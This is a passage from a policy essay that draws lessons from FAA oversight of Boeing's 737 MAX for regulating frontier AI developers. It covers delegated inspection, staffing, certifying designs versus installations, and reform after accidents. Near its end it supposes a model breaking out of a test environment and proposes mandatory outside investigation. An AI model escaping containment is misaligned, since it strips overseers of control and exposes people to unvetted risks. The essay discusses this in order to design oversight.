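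The FAA gave a similar reason for returning the authority. If Boeing's staff handle the final certificates, government inspectors can spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they have a better chance of finding faults. The FAA stayed more closely involved in approving designs. For the MAX 7, which it approved in August 2026, it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts.

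As a remedy for AI, taking authority back makes little sense, because no agency has delegated any to American developers.

The way the FAA returned Boeing's authority is more useful. Boeing and the FAA took turns for nearly ten months, and the FAA compared eight months of their findings before it decided. An AI regulator could likewise repeat some of a developer's assessments and rely on the developer more if the results agreed. But it would have less to compare, because a developer might release only a few quite different frontier models in eight months, while Boeing could build more than 300 MAX jets at the permitted rate, all to much the same design. Agreement would also be weak evidence about rare dangers, since both sides could miss the same one.

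### Replacing company engineers with government ones

The House committee's staff thought some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed to represent its interests. Replacing them with government engineers would remove their conflict of interest, but would help only if the new engineers had the expertise to find problems, clear criteria for judging them, and managers who would support a refusal to approve.

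The FAA did not always meet these conditions. In early 2021 its office overseeing Boeing still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to the Senate committee's report. FAA staff told the 2024 panel that the agency's managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated staff, without consulting them. Jacobsen says the FAA's leadership also supported Boeing's effort to keep the MAX's recertification mainly to MCAS, leaving out problems such as the confusing system of crew alerts. Government engineers can therefore face some of the same pressure as engineers at Boeing.

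The lack of criteria is an even bigger obstacle for AI, because a government examiner would have no equivalent of Part 25 to hold a developer to.

This is a reason not to replace the companies' testers yet, but not a reason to delay hiring. Somebody has to write the criteria, and people who have examined real models will write better ones. Staffing also takes time. Congress told the FAA in 2020 to review whether it had enough technical experts, and the agency missed the September 2021 deadline. The panel found in 2024 that experienced staff were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversaw it. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

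### Certifying a design once

AI products change too often for a single approval to cover them for long, even though each version's weights are fixed.

The door-panel failure shows another limit, because the panel's design was sound but Boeing had assembled one aircraft incorrectly. An AI regulator should not ignore this kind of fault, even though exact copies of a model cannot be misassembled. Anthropic's misconfigured exercises were a close equivalent, and a company could make the same sort of mistake with an approved model by connecting it to the wrong database or leaving a filter switched off.

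A regulator would therefore need something like an airworthiness certificate as well as a type certificate. It could approve each version of the model and its intended safeguards once, then require an automatic check that each important installation matches what it approved. These checks could run daily on systems the developer runs itself, which is more often than inspectors could check aircraft.

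### Waiting for an accident

Decades of reform after crashes have made flying very safe, but the reforms after the MAX crashes were slow and incomplete. Safety management systems are an example. In 2009, when the FAA asked whether manufacturers should have to adopt them, Boeing replied that it expected little benefit for itself and preferred a voluntary approach. In 2015, it promised to introduce one as part of a legal settlement. In 2020, after the MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Congress ordered the FAA to make the systems compulsory, and the FAA issued the final rule in 2024.

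Even a disaster may not keep attention on safety for long. James Reason, a scholar of safety culture whom the panel quotes, warned that a company's new commitment to safety after a bad accident is often short-lived. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet five years after the second crash the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Congress also retreated from a deadline that would have forced Boeing to give the remaining MAX versions a modern alerting system. Jacobsen attributes this to Boeing's lobbying.

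The first major AI disaster might be too large to recover from, so it is better to learn from the near misses of 2026. Nobody died, the records survived, and several companies have had similar failures. Congress could decide now what should happen after the next near miss. If a model breaks out of a test environment, for instance, the law could require an outside investigation with a legal right to the records and make the developer stop similar tests until it has found and fixed the cause.
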